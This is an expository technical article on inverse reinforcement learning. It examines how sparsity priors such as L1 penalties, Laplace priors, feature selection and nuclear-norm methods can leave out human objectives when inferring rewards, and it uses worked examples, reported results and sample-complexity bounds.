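# Sparsity priors in reward inference and the risk of recovering too few human objectives

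## Inferring rewards from behaviour, and what sparse means

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods use machine learning to infer what an agent wants from what it does. They take a record of behaviour, such as a few hundred motorway journeys, and produce a reward function, which gives each situation a number for how good it is. Many reward functions fit the same record, so every method needs a way to choose among them. A common choice is a function in which most of the numbers are exactly zero, and the preference for such functions is called a sparsity prior. This prior makes the inference manageable, but the resulting function can omit things the person cares about, and the omission matters more when a capable machine maximises that function.

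### A driver joining a motorway

*A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) uses the example of a driver merging from a slip road into heavy traffic, which illustrates most of the vocabulary. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, here the positions and speeds of the nearby cars. An action is something the driver can do next, such as braking or accelerating gently. The other drivers are not wholly predictable, so transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after the driver acts. A policy is the driver's rule for choosing an action in each state.

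The reward function R gives each state a number (in some versions, each pair of state and action). The driver cares about the whole manoeuvre and not only about the next second, so the quantity to maximise is a sum over time:

V = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Here E means the average over random outcomes, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35 now. An optimal policy maximises V from every state. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with R and looks for such a policy.

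Writing R by hand is harder than it looks. Arora and Doshi try it for the merge, giving +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for an action that takes it further away. This covers one thing the driver wants. It leaves out keeping a safe distance behind the car in front and not pulling in too close ahead of the car behind, and every addition needs tuning against the rest. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), picked driving as their example because it is hard to write down exactly how a driver's goals trade off.

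IRL reverses the problem. The learner has the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and a set of demonstrations (recorded behaviour), and has to find the reward function that best explains the demonstrations. Arora and Doshi repeat Stuart Russell's argument that inferring the reward is better than copying the driver's policy, because a small change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward behind it usually still applies. For example, a driver on an unfamiliar slip road has to act differently but still wants to avoid crashing.

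### Why one record has many explanations

If R is zero in every state, every policy earns zero, so all policies are optimal, including the driver's. The zero reward is therefore consistent with any behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) treats this as its central difficulty and calls it degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal.

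Excluding the zero reward does not help much. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that moves from location A to location B. It may like B, or it may dislike A. Both explanations fit the observed behaviour, but they lead to different predictions if the agent starts at a third location, C. If it likes B, it will go there, but if it only dislikes A, it has no reason to leave C.

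Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to each in a task that runs indefinitely, does not change the ranking of policies. The ambiguity between liking B and disliking A is harmful because a machine that acts on the wrong hypothesis will do the wrong thing at C.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour cannot uniquely identify the reward. They credit the observation to Russell in 1998.

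Does it help to assume a less perfect demonstrator? In maximum causal entropy IRL, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the most popular formulation, the agent takes better actions more often without always taking the best one. This does get rid of the zero reward, which would now predict aimless driving, with every action equally likely. Plenty of others survive. Shehab and colleagues work with rewards that may change from one time step to the next, and for that setting they use a formula that covers the entire set. Take the observed policy π and any function ν of state and time whatever (zero at the end of the task). Then the reward

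r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γE[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

produces exactly π, where s′ is the next state. The ν terms work like a deposit. The agent pays for the state it is about to enter and gets the payment back on arrival, so the total shifts by the same amount for every policy and nothing in the behaviour changes. In a small world of 25 states and 10 time steps, that leaves 250 numbers which no quantity of observation will settle.

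Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to an added constant. Few observers can arrange either condition for a human. The result also assumes that the observer knows the person's planner (the process, errors included, by which the person turns a reward into behaviour). *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that without this knowledge, no number of environments is enough.

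So a method has to choose a reward, and according to Shehab and colleagues, the field has no general consensus on how. Some methods choose the reward under which the demonstrated policy outperforms the next-best policy by the widest margin. Others choose the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. Either rule can be combined with a preference for simple rewards.

### Features, weights and what a penalty assumes

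A separate number for every possible arrangement of cars on a motorway is hopeless, so most of the classical work assumes that the reward is a weighted sum:

R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₖfₖ(s)

Each f is a feature, a measurable property of the state: the speed difference, the gap ahead, the gap behind, and the seconds already spent on the slip road. Each w is a weight that sets how much its feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. In one well-known application that Arora and Doshi describe, researchers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features, then used the learned reward to train a real remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

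With a linear reward, the value of a policy is also a weighted sum, w₁μ₁ + … + wₖμₖ, where μᵢ is the expected discounted total of feature i under that policy. A feature with a weight of zero adds nothing to the sum, so the optimiser chooses a policy without regard to how much of that feature it produces. An objective is something a person cares about for itself. In a linear reward, it is a feature whose true weight is not zero, so objectives can be counted.

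Now for the choice among weights. Write D for the demonstrations. The likelihood P(D | w) is the probability of seeing that behaviour from someone whose weights are w. The prior P(w) is the probability of those weights before anyone has seen any behaviour, and the posterior P(w | D) is their probability afterwards. Bayes' rule makes the posterior proportional to the likelihood times the prior, or in logarithms:

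log P(w | D) = log P(D | w) + log P(w) + constant

The weights that maximise this are the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the single reward function with the highest posterior density. Maximising the log-likelihood minus a penalty on large weights is the same calculation, because the penalty takes the place of −log P(w). An engineer who adds the penalty just to keep the answer simple has therefore assumed a prior, whether or not they meant to.

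Two penalties are common. The L1 penalty is λ(|w₁| + … + |wₖ|), where the penalty strength λ sets how much it counts relative to fit to the data. It corresponds to a Laplace prior, whose density for each weight is proportional to exp(−λ|w|), with a sharp peak at zero and fairly long tails. The L2 penalty is λ(w₁² + … + wₖ²). It corresponds to a Gaussian prior on each weight, with mean zero and variance 1/(2λ).

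The L1 and L2 penalties behave very differently near zero. The L1 penalty rises by λ per unit of weight, even at zero, so a weight stays at zero unless moving it improves the log-likelihood faster than that. The L2 penalty is flat at zero, so almost any evidence moves the weight away from it. Suppose that, without a penalty, the fitted weights would be 2 for speed matching and 0.3 for the gap behind, and that the log-likelihood falls by five times the squared distance from each of those values. With λ at 5, the L2 penalty halves the weights to 1 and 0.15. The L1 penalty reduces each by 0.5 but stops at zero, which leaves 1.5 for speed matching and zero for the gap behind.

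The Laplace prior assumes that a person's weight on any given feature is almost never exactly zero. The exact zeros appear because the method reports only the peak of the posterior. The rest of the posterior still gives probability to nonzero weights on the gap behind. Some other priors do put positive probability on a weight of exactly zero.

### Four meanings of simple

Papers on IRL use "sparse", "parsimonious" and "simple" for at least four properties, which can come apart.

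A reward can be sparse in the sense that it is non-zero in few states. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a method for finding such rewards that goes back to Ng and Russell's algorithm. The method lists each state's reward and subtracts λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values from the quantity being maximised. The resulting reward is typically zero everywhere except at a goal.

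Or it can put weight on few features, which is what the L1 penalty on w encourages.

Sparse can also mean that the reward rarely changes over time. Shehab and colleagues look for a reward that changes at as few time steps as possible, and they cite Occam's razor as a reason.

Finally, a reward can have a short description, which usually means that a short computer program can compute it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* studies a simplicity prior over pairs of planner and reward. This prior depends on how complicated the pair is, not on how many zeros the reward contains.

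Only the number of weighted features bears directly on the number of objectives. A courier's reward might be zero until the van reaches its destination, where it depends on ten things, such as punctuality, the state of the parcels and the fuel left. This reward is very sparse when counted by states, but it has ten objectives. A driver who only dislikes time on the road has a reward of −1 in every state and a single objective. How rarely a reward changes does not indicate the number of objectives either, since a person can keep the same forty for life. Description length is also a poor guide, because a short program can add up a hundred features with equal weights, while a single feature with a complicated definition may need a long program.

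The number of features also depends on who draws up the list. In Shehab and colleagues' second problem, the algorithm invents the features itself and tries to use as few as possible. Any reward that never changes then needs exactly one feature, the reward itself, however many things the person had in mind. The count is informative about the person's objectives only if the list is fixed beforehand and its entries match what the person cares about.

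In ordinary reinforcement learning, a "sparse reward" is instead one that arrives rarely. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) mentions sparsity in this sense when discussing credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions led to an outcome, such as which moves won a game of Go. Rare rewards make learning harder when the reward function is already given, whereas IRL has to infer the reward function and uses sparsity as a reason to prefer one candidate over another. A reward can be sparse in one sense but not the other, as with the courier's, which arrives rarely but has many objectives, and the impatient driver's, which has one objective but arrives every second.

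### The prior as a claim about the person

Researchers choose a sparsity prior because it makes an otherwise unsolvable problem solvable. But using it also means assuming that few of the listed features matter to the person, which may be false.

Critics of IRL have more often questioned related assumptions. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) objects to the assumed planner. It warns that IRL might not scale safely because it relies on the "faulty assumption" that human demonstrators are optimising a specific reward function, when people are often irrational or ill-informed. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) comes closer to questioning sparsity, though it is concerned more with the missing structure among values than with their number. It argues that a machine could infer some of a person's values from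 their other values as well as from behaviour, and that the widespread use of simple utility functions has hidden this possibility.

Shehab and colleagues, by contrast, write that "in many applications, the rewards are indeed parsimonious". This is quite plausible for engineered tasks, since a designer who wants a robot to reach a shelf can often write the reward in a line or two. Their tests use gridworlds, which are small artificial maps, and success there shows that the method can recover a parsimonious reward where one exists. It doesn't show whether a human driver has one, which is an empirical question.

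## How inference algorithms come to select sparse rewards

An IRL algorithm returns reward weights of exactly zero only if some step produces them. That step may be a penalty, a prior, or an engineer's choice of features before fitting. Several well-known methods have no such step and almost never return a zero.

### A linear programme that charges for reward

The first algorithm in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* is for a small world where the observer knows the person's whole policy. It takes that policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor as inputs and solves for the rewards, one number for each state.

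Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem out in full. Take a state i and an action a that the person does not choose there. Let m(i, a) be the expected value of the next state after the person's own action, minus its expected value after a, assuming that the person follows the usual policy from then on. The policy is optimal exactly when m(i, a) is at least zero for every state and every alternative. The all-zero reward passes this test, so the programme adds two preferences:

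maximise Σᵢ minₐ m(i, a) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to m(i, a) ≥ 0 and |R(s)| ≤ R_max

The first sum totals the margin by which the person's action beats the next-best one over all states. The second is the L1 penalty. The limit R_max is needed because doubling every reward doubles the margin, so the rewards could otherwise grow forever.

A corridor of three rooms shows where the zeros come from. The person always walks right and then stays in room 3. The only alternative is to go left, which in room 1 means staying put. With γ at 0.5, the margins in rooms 1, 2 and 3 are

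−R(1) + 0.5R(2) + 0.5R(3)

−R(1) − 0.5R(2) + 1.5R(3)

R(3) − R(2)

and they add up to −2R(1) − R(2) + 3R(3). A unit of reward (or of punishment) in room 2 can therefore add 1 to the total margin, and it costs λ. It is worth having only while λ is below 1. For room 1 the threshold is 2, and for room 3 it is 3. With R_max at 1, the programme returns:

| Penalty strength λ | R(1) | R(2) | R(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
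| below 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| between 1 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| between 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| above 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The thresholds depend on the layout of the corridor, the policy and the discount factor, but not on how strongly the person feels about any room. Someone who detests room 1 and someone who is indifferent to it both walk right, and the programme gives them the same reward function.

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) reproduces figures from Ng and Russell's grid-world experiments. In one of their reward functions, only one state has a reward, and the estimated reward becomes simpler as λ grows. This test favours an L1 penalty because the true reward is about as sparse as a non-zero reward can be.

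Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, prove that there is a critical value of λ at or above which the zero reward is optimal. In the corridor it is 3. They suggest searching for a λ slightly below the critical value, which yields what they call the "simplest" reward for the problem. In the corridor that would be a reward in room 3 and nothing elsewhere. This rule conveniently spares the engineer from tuning λ by hand, but it picks nearly the strongest penalty that leaves any reward at all, without any evidence about how many things the person cares about.

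Zhu and colleagues also ran the programme on a 16 × 16 grid, with λ set to 2. The computation took 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would mean the same pattern, and a random reward would score about 0). The best policy under the recovered reward matched the true policy in 94% of states. The constraints make the true policy's action optimal in every state, so the remaining 6% are presumably ties, where the recovered reward makes two actions equally good.

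The programme works less well for a person who pursues several goals in turn. Someone who walks left to fetch a key and then right to open a door takes opposite actions in the same room, and perhaps no reward that depends only on the room makes both optimal. Zhu and colleagues warn that the programme is then likely to return a reward of zero everywhere. They propose splitting the record whenever the goal changes and fitting a separate reward to each piece. Their example is a "greedy snake" that chases one rewarded square at a time around a 48 × 48 grid. They give the algorithm the times at which to split the record.

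Komanduru and Honorio keep the L1 norm but drop the trade-off. They require every margin to be at least 1, which excludes the zero reward, and then look for the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values. They also derive a guarantee on how much data this needs. In the corridor, their rule gives −0.5 in room 1, 0 in room 2 and 1 in room 3. This reward has two non-zero entries, whereas the trade-off with λ just below the critical value leaves one. Both rules favour sparse rewards, but only Komanduru and Honorio's implies that this person minds being in room 1.

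### Bayesian IRL and the choice of estimate

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), replace the single answer with a probability for every reward function. They no longer need a complete or faultless policy. The input is a list of observed states and actions, and the model of the person is

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α Q*(s, a, R))

where Q* is the discounted total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The number α expresses confidence in the person's ability to choose well. With α at zero the person acts at random, and with a very large α the person almost never errs.

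"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" treats the prior as a separate choice and offers several. A uniform prior suits an observer who knows only the range of possible rewards. The paper recommends a Gaussian or Laplace prior where most states have "negligible rewards", which it considers true of many real-world problems. For planning tasks it suggests a Beta distribution, which puts most of its probability near the two ends of the range, so that a state is probably either a goal or worth very little. It also describes a prior for adventure games in which neighbouring states tend to have related rewards, and this prior did significantly better than the uninformed priors in the paper's tests.

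Their second theorem connects this framework to the linear programme. When the person's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior. (They state this without printing a proof.)

The exact zeros disappear if the engineer reports the posterior mean instead of the peak. In the earlier example of the driver's weight on the gap behind, the posterior density is proportional to

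exp(−5(w − 0.3)² − 5|w|)

The MAP estimate is zero, but about 70% of the posterior probability lies on positive weights, and the posterior mean is about 0.10. From the same data and prior, an engineer who reports the mean keeps a small concern for the car behind, while one who reports the MAP estimate drops it.

Ramachandran and Amir prefer the posterior mean to the highest peak, because the posterior in IRL typically has several peaks and the highest may not represent the rest. They also prove that the policy that is optimal for the mean reward minimizes expected loss over the posterior. To compute the mean, they take a random walk in small steps through the space of reward functions, visiting probable rewards more often, and average the rewards visited. An average of many different values is practically never exactly zero. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*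 (2024) extends this kind of sampling to continuous spaces.

Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), argue for using the peak of the posterior (the MAP estimate) rather than its mean. The mean averages over every reward function, including infinitely many that conflict with the observed behaviour, so it can conflict with that behaviour too. In their example, a chain of five states, the correct action is always to move right. Even with a prior centred on the true reward, the policy for the posterior mean moves the wrong way in the first state, while the policy for the MAP estimate chooses the correct action in every state.

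Their grid-world experiments only partly support them. With a Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate beat the mean in all four settings where they ran both, on weight accuracy and on the quality of the resulting policy. With a uniform prior, the MAP weights were less accurate than the mean's in all four, though the MAP policy was better in three. Neither paper reports a test of the Laplace prior, so these experiments can't settle whether the mean better preserves a person's small objectives.

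### Maximum entropy with a tolerance

Maximum-entropy IRL starts from whole journeys. In its basic form, the probability of a journey τ is proportional to exp(w₁φ₁(τ) + … + wₖφₖ(τ)), where φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along the journey. The method looks for the weights that make the demonstrated journeys most probable. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) gives the slope of the log-likelihood that this search follows. Per journey, and for each feature, it is

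slopeᵢ = (average of feature i in the demonstrations) − (average of feature i under the model)

Without a penalty, the search stops when every slope is zero, which means that the model reproduces all the demonstrated averages.

An L1 penalty changes the stopping point, because each unit of weight now costs λ. At the optimum:

- if wᵢ > 0, the demonstrated average exceeds the model's by exactly λ
- if wᵢ < 0, it falls short of the model's by exactly λ
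- if wᵢ = 0, the two averages differ by at most λ

The penalised method therefore matches the averages only to within a tolerance of λ. A feature gets zero weight when the rest of the model already brings its average within that tolerance.

Suppose a driver's merges have two yes-or-no features, whether the car matches the speed of the traffic and whether it leaves a wide gap behind. With both weights at zero, the model predicts each feature in half of all merges, independently of the other. The driver matches speed in 90% of merges and leaves a wide gap in 56%. Without a penalty, the fitted weights are 2.20 for speed and 0.24 for the gap. With λ at 0.1, the fitted model predicts matched speed in 80% of merges, 0.1 below the observed rate, and the speed weight drops to 1.39. The gap weight drops to zero because 56% is within 0.1 of the 50% that a zero weight predicts.

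Whether that is a mistake depends on the number of recorded merges. With 50, 56% could easily be a fluke, and a zero is reasonable. With 5,000, it is almost certainly a real tendency, but a tolerance of 0.1 still removes it. If the engineer applies the penalty to the total log-likelihood of N journeys instead of the average, the tolerance is λ/N, which shrinks as the record grows, so the gap eventually gets a nonzero weight. Two programs with the same λ can therefore treat a weak preference very differently.

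An L1 penalty doesn't always produce a sparse reward. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) combines L1 and L2 penalties (the elastic net), but applies them to the change in the weights at each step of the search. Each step then changes the weights of only the most important features. Different steps can change different weights, and the penalty is zero for any weight that doesn't change, even a nonzero one, so the final reward may have no zero weights.

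### Choosing the features first

Other methods choose features before fitting any weights. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* both use an algorithm to select a set of features, then find their weights with ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, and finally train a policy on the resulting reward with reinforcement learning.

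The second stage has no sparsity penalty and doesn't need one, because any feature the selection stage leaves out has a weight of zero whatever the demonstrations contain. This is stricter than an L1 penalty, under which a large enough mismatch can always pull a weight away from zero. If the selection stage drops the gap to the car behind, even ten thousand demonstrations of careful merging will not restore it, because the fitted model has no term for it. The fit might still look good, since a driver who keeps well clear of the car behind probably does other things that the remaining features capture.

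Feature construction works in the opposite direction. The engineer supplies simple components, such as "there is a car in the next lane" and "the car is above the speed limit", and the algorithm combines them into compound features when the existing ones cannot express a reward that fits the behaviour. It can add a feature that nobody thought to list, if the components can express it. The feature set stays sparse because it starts small and grows only when needed to fit the behaviour, so an objective that makes no visible difference to the demonstrations never leads to a new feature.

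### Few switches and few features

Shehab and colleagues study rewards that vary over time, and their two algorithms produce zeros in places that the methods above don't touch.

Their first algorithm minimises the number of switches, the moments at which the reward function changes, so the sparsity is in the differences between one time step's reward and the next. A greedy method solves this problem exactly, although minimising such a count is hard in general and usually requires an L1-type approximation. The method works backwards from the last time step to find the longest final stretch of behaviour that one constant reward can explain. It uses binary search to find where that stretch begins, checking each candidate by testing whether a set of linear equations has a solution. It then places a switch there and repeats the search on the earlier behaviour. Because each stretch reaches back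 as far as possible, no other arrangement covers the whole period with fewer switches.

They tested it on a 5 × 5 grid over 50 time steps, with five true switches at random times and ten different reward functions. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five switches every time. With a policy estimated from recorded journeys, the results depended on the amount of data:

| Recorded journeys | Switches found, on average | Agreement with the true stretches |
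|---|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

The agreement score is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random guesses. The algorithm errs only by finding too few switches. With less data, it allows a wider band of error around the estimated policy, more of the constant rewards fit inside the band, and it finds fewer switches. Shehab and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the algorithm explains uncertain data with a simpler model. For someone who wants to know how often a person's reward changed, it is a large bias towards too few changes. With 200,000 journeys across 25 squares, far more than anyone will record of a human being, the algorithm found about one switch in five. The test was severe, though, because some of the changes in reward were small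 and the 99.99% confidence level makes the band wide.

Their second algorithm minimises the number of features. It places the reward functions for all time steps side by side as the columns of a matrix. If two features suffice, every column is a weighted sum of the same two columns, and the matrix has rank 2. Minimising rank is again hard, so they minimise the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Each singular value measures how much the matrix varies along one of its independent directions, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The nuclear norm is therefore an L1 penalty on the singular values, and it sets small ones to exactly zero, just as the L1 penalty on weights does.

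In the test, the agent had a "home" square and a "water" square, and the importance of each drifted over time. The algorithm recovered the two features more cleanly than an earlier method for time-varying rewards, though the earlier method was given much less data because it could not handle as much. However, any two independent mixtures of "home" and "water" fit exactly as well as the originals, so Shehab and colleagues had to rotate the recovered features into line with the true ones before comparing them. They could do this because they had built the world and knew its true features. With a real person, the method could show that two features are enough without identifying what they are.

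They also tested the recovered reward in two new grids, one with added barriers and one with "sticky" squares that are difficult to leave. They scored each resulting policy by how probable it made an ideal agent's journeys in the new grid. The recovered reward closed about 94% of the gap between reusing the old policy and the ideal in the grid with barriers, and 73% in the sticky one. Standard maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that the reward never changes, did worse than the old policy in both grids, even though it had the true features.

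### Methods that do not favour zeros

Much of IRL has no preference for sparse rewards. Choi and Kim show that several older algorithms are MAP estimates under different priors, none of which is a Laplace prior. Maximum-entropy IRL without a penalty, a method that matches the person's policy directly, and a method that sets up the inference as a game all correspond to a uniform prior. Maximum-margin planning, which looks for a reward that separates the person's policy from all others, corresponds to a Gaussian prior. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* includes a preference for sparse rewards in its algorithm for complete policies, but its algorithm for recorded journeys is on Choi and Kim's list with a uniform prior.

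How a method limits the size of its weights can determine whether it selects a sparse reward. Suppose the demonstrations exceed a rival policy by 3, 2 and 1 on three features, and the method chooses weights to maximize the total weighted lead. If the squares of the weights may add up to at most 1 (an L2 limit), the best weights are 0.80, 0.53 and 0.27, in proportion to the lead on each feature. If the absolute values may add up to at most 1 (an L1 limit), the best weights are 1, 0 and 0. Under the L2 limit, a feature gets zero weight only if the demonstrations and the rival policy score equally on it.

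Unpenalised maximum-entropy IRL also gives a feature zero weight only when the other features reproduce its demonstrated average exactly, which hardly ever happens with real data. In the version that Shehab and colleagues use, the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for the randomness of its policy. This bonus regularises the policy rather than the reward, so among the rewards that explain the person's behaviour, it does not favour those with more zeros.

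Methods without a sparsity prior make a different error. They give weight to features that the demonstrator doesn't care about. In a simulated car race from Choi and Kim, the fast driver cared about only two of five features, reaching the goal (a weight of 1) and high speed (0.1). With a Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate was 1.00 for the goal and 0.29 for high speed, but also −0.19 for leaving the track, −0.13 for low speed and −0.03 for standing still. A car that followed these weights took about 25 steps to reach the goal, while the driver took 20.

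## What sparsity saves in data and computation

The car race had only five features, and the fit without a sparsity prior still gave weight to three that the driver ignored. A realistic list might have hundreds or thousands of features, and in a short record of behaviour many irrelevant ones will look slightly relevant by chance. A sparsity prior removes most of these false signals. The clearest evidence of how much data this saves comes from a related problem, in which people compare options instead of demonstrating behaviour.

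### Fewer comparisons

*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) studies a person choosing between two options, such as two phones. The reward is a weighted sum of d features, and the person usually picks the option with the higher reward. Yao and colleagues argue that only a few features matter in a given context. A phone buyer may look at the price, the camera and the interface, and hardly care where the phone was made.

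Suppose that only k of the d weights are non-zero, and that error is the average squared mistake in the estimated difference in reward between the two options. With n comparisons, the lowest error that any method can guarantee is of order d/n if it ignores sparsity and (k/n) log(d/k) if it uses it. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, d is 1,000 and k log(d/k) is about 46, so, ignoring constants, the sparse method needs about a twentieth of the comparisons. The logarithm appears because the method does not know in advance which ten features matter.

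A method that reached that rate exactly would have to try all of the roughly 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten features. The L1 penalty avoids this search by making the problem convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. It also doesn't require the engineer to know k. In general, its guaranteed error shrinks only like √((k/n) log d), so halving the error takes four times the data. If the features in the comparisons are not too close to being copies of one another, the guarantee improves to (k/n) log d, and doubling the data is enough. Real options often fail this condition; for example, expensive phones tend to have good cameras. When the condition holds, the bound also covers the weights themselves, though a single small weight can still be estimated as zero without violating the bound.

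Yao and colleagues tested the L1 penalty on human judgements about which of two chatbot replies is better. They used a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to turn each reply into 2,048 numbers, and fitted one weight to each number. With only 800 comparisons, there are more weights than judgements, so an unpenalised fit can usually match every judgement, including the noise. The penalty improved accuracy on unseen comparisons by at least 3%. When they retrained the whole model instead of only the last layer, the gain was 0.9%.

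On one of the two datasets, the penalised fit kept about 92 features with 800 comparisons and about 154 with 3,200, though the raters' concerns presumably did not increase to match. The penalty weakens as the data grow, so the number of features kept depends on the size of the dataset as well as on the raters. This makes the penalised fit a poor way to count objectives, although it predicts choices well.

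### Easier to compute and to read

Optimising with an L1 penalty is easier than searching exactly for the best small set of features, but it has no such advantage over an L2 penalty, which is also convex. Assuming few features saves more computation when the features are unknown. Shehab and colleagues point out that searching for features and weights together is in general NP-hard (no known method solves every case quickly), and that even checking whether an answer is locally optimal can be intractable. Their nuclear-norm method replaces this search with a convex problem.

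People can also check a short reward. In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiments, one of the two drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm produced weights over 15 features. For the "nice" style, the weights included −0.077 for a collision and 0.032 for the right-hand lane, which are easy to interpret. For a driver who stays in the middle lane and ignores other cars, they included 0.009 for a collision, −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right. The collision weight is the kind of small term that a sparsity prior removes. The gap between the two outer lanes is harder to explain, because the description of the style doesn't distinguish between them, and a sparsity penalty would not necessarily close it.

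People can read a sparse fit only if its features have names. The 92 numbers that remain in the language model have none, so nobody can read its sparse fit.

### Abbeel and Ng's bound

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm learns a policy from demonstrations in rounds. In each round it looks for the weights under which the driver most outperforms every policy found so far, and then computes the best policy for those weights. It stops when no choice of weights puts the driver ahead by more than a set amount. Their theorem gives a number of demonstrations that is enough for this to work:

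m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

- m is the number of demonstrations, each an independent journey
- k is the number of features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1
- γ is the discount factor
- ε is the largest acceptable shortfall from the driver's performance, measured in total discounted reward
- δ is the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails

The absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, so the total reward of a journey cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the formula gives:

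| Discount factor | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| γ = 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |

Someone who gave one demonstration a minute, day and night, would need about 230 years for 120 million and 40,000 years for 21 billion.

These numbers follow from how the proof bounds the error in the learner's estimate of the driver's average total for each feature. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of m bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value, and it requires a hundred times the data for ten times the precision. A longer horizon widens the range of the totals, so moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the data required by a hundred. The k inside the logarithm covers the chance that any one of the k estimates is too far off. The k in front appears because the proof measures the combined error as a straight-line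 distance. Errors of size e on k features can put the estimate e√k away from the truth, so each error has to be smaller by a factor of √k. The data required grows with the square of the precision, so this multiplies it by k.

### Must values be low-dimensional to be learnable?

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this formula to human values in general. If people had 1,000 independent values, a machine would need at least 20 billion demonstrations to learn them, and "we are doomed". With ten values, it would need about 200 times fewer. The post concludes that human values are learnable only because evolution forced motivation through a few narrow channels, and that this also made those values inconsistent. Its author claims to be confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

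The argument treats a number that suffices as a number that is needed. Abbeel and Ng's own experiments came nowhere near it. On a 128 × 128 grid with 64 features and γ at 0.99, the formula with the post's ε and δ asks for about a billion demonstrations. In practice a few were enough to approach the expert's performance, and each driving style took one. Read as a requirement, the formula would also rule out ten-dimensional values, since nobody can supply 120 million demonstrations either. (The post concedes that the reduction does not make the task easy.)

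Much of the large number of demonstrations comes from the strict tolerance. The post describes ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance, but at γ = 0.99 the total reward can reach 100, so 0.1 is only 0.1% of the maximum. With a true 10% tolerance, the discount factor cancels out of the formula, which then gives about 12,000 demonstrations for ten features and 2.1 million for 1,000. A strict tolerance can still be reasonable, because the guarantee has to hold even if all the person's weight lies on a single feature, such as avoiding collisions. In that case, a 10% tolerance would let the car spend up to a tenth of its discounted time in collisions when the driver had none.

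The factor of 200 is the weakest part, because most of it comes from the proof. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), treat the problem as a game in which an opponent picks the least favourable weights and the learner picks a policy. Their bound has k only inside the logarithm:

m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

If the other sources of error are negligible, ε′ is a third of ε. With the same settings as before, increasing the number of features from ten to 1,000 raises the number of demonstrations needed from about 108 million to about 191 million, which is less than double. Because the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, errors in the estimates cannot change the value of a policy by more than the largest error on any one feature, so the analysis does not need the straight-line distance. Syed and Schapire believe that the same analysis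 applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, citing a personal communication from Abbeel.

Their algorithm also reduces computation. Each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, and the number of rounds grows with ln k instead of k ln k. Going from 10 features to 1,000 triples the guaranteed number of rounds, while the number in Abbeel and Ng's guarantee rises about 150-fold.

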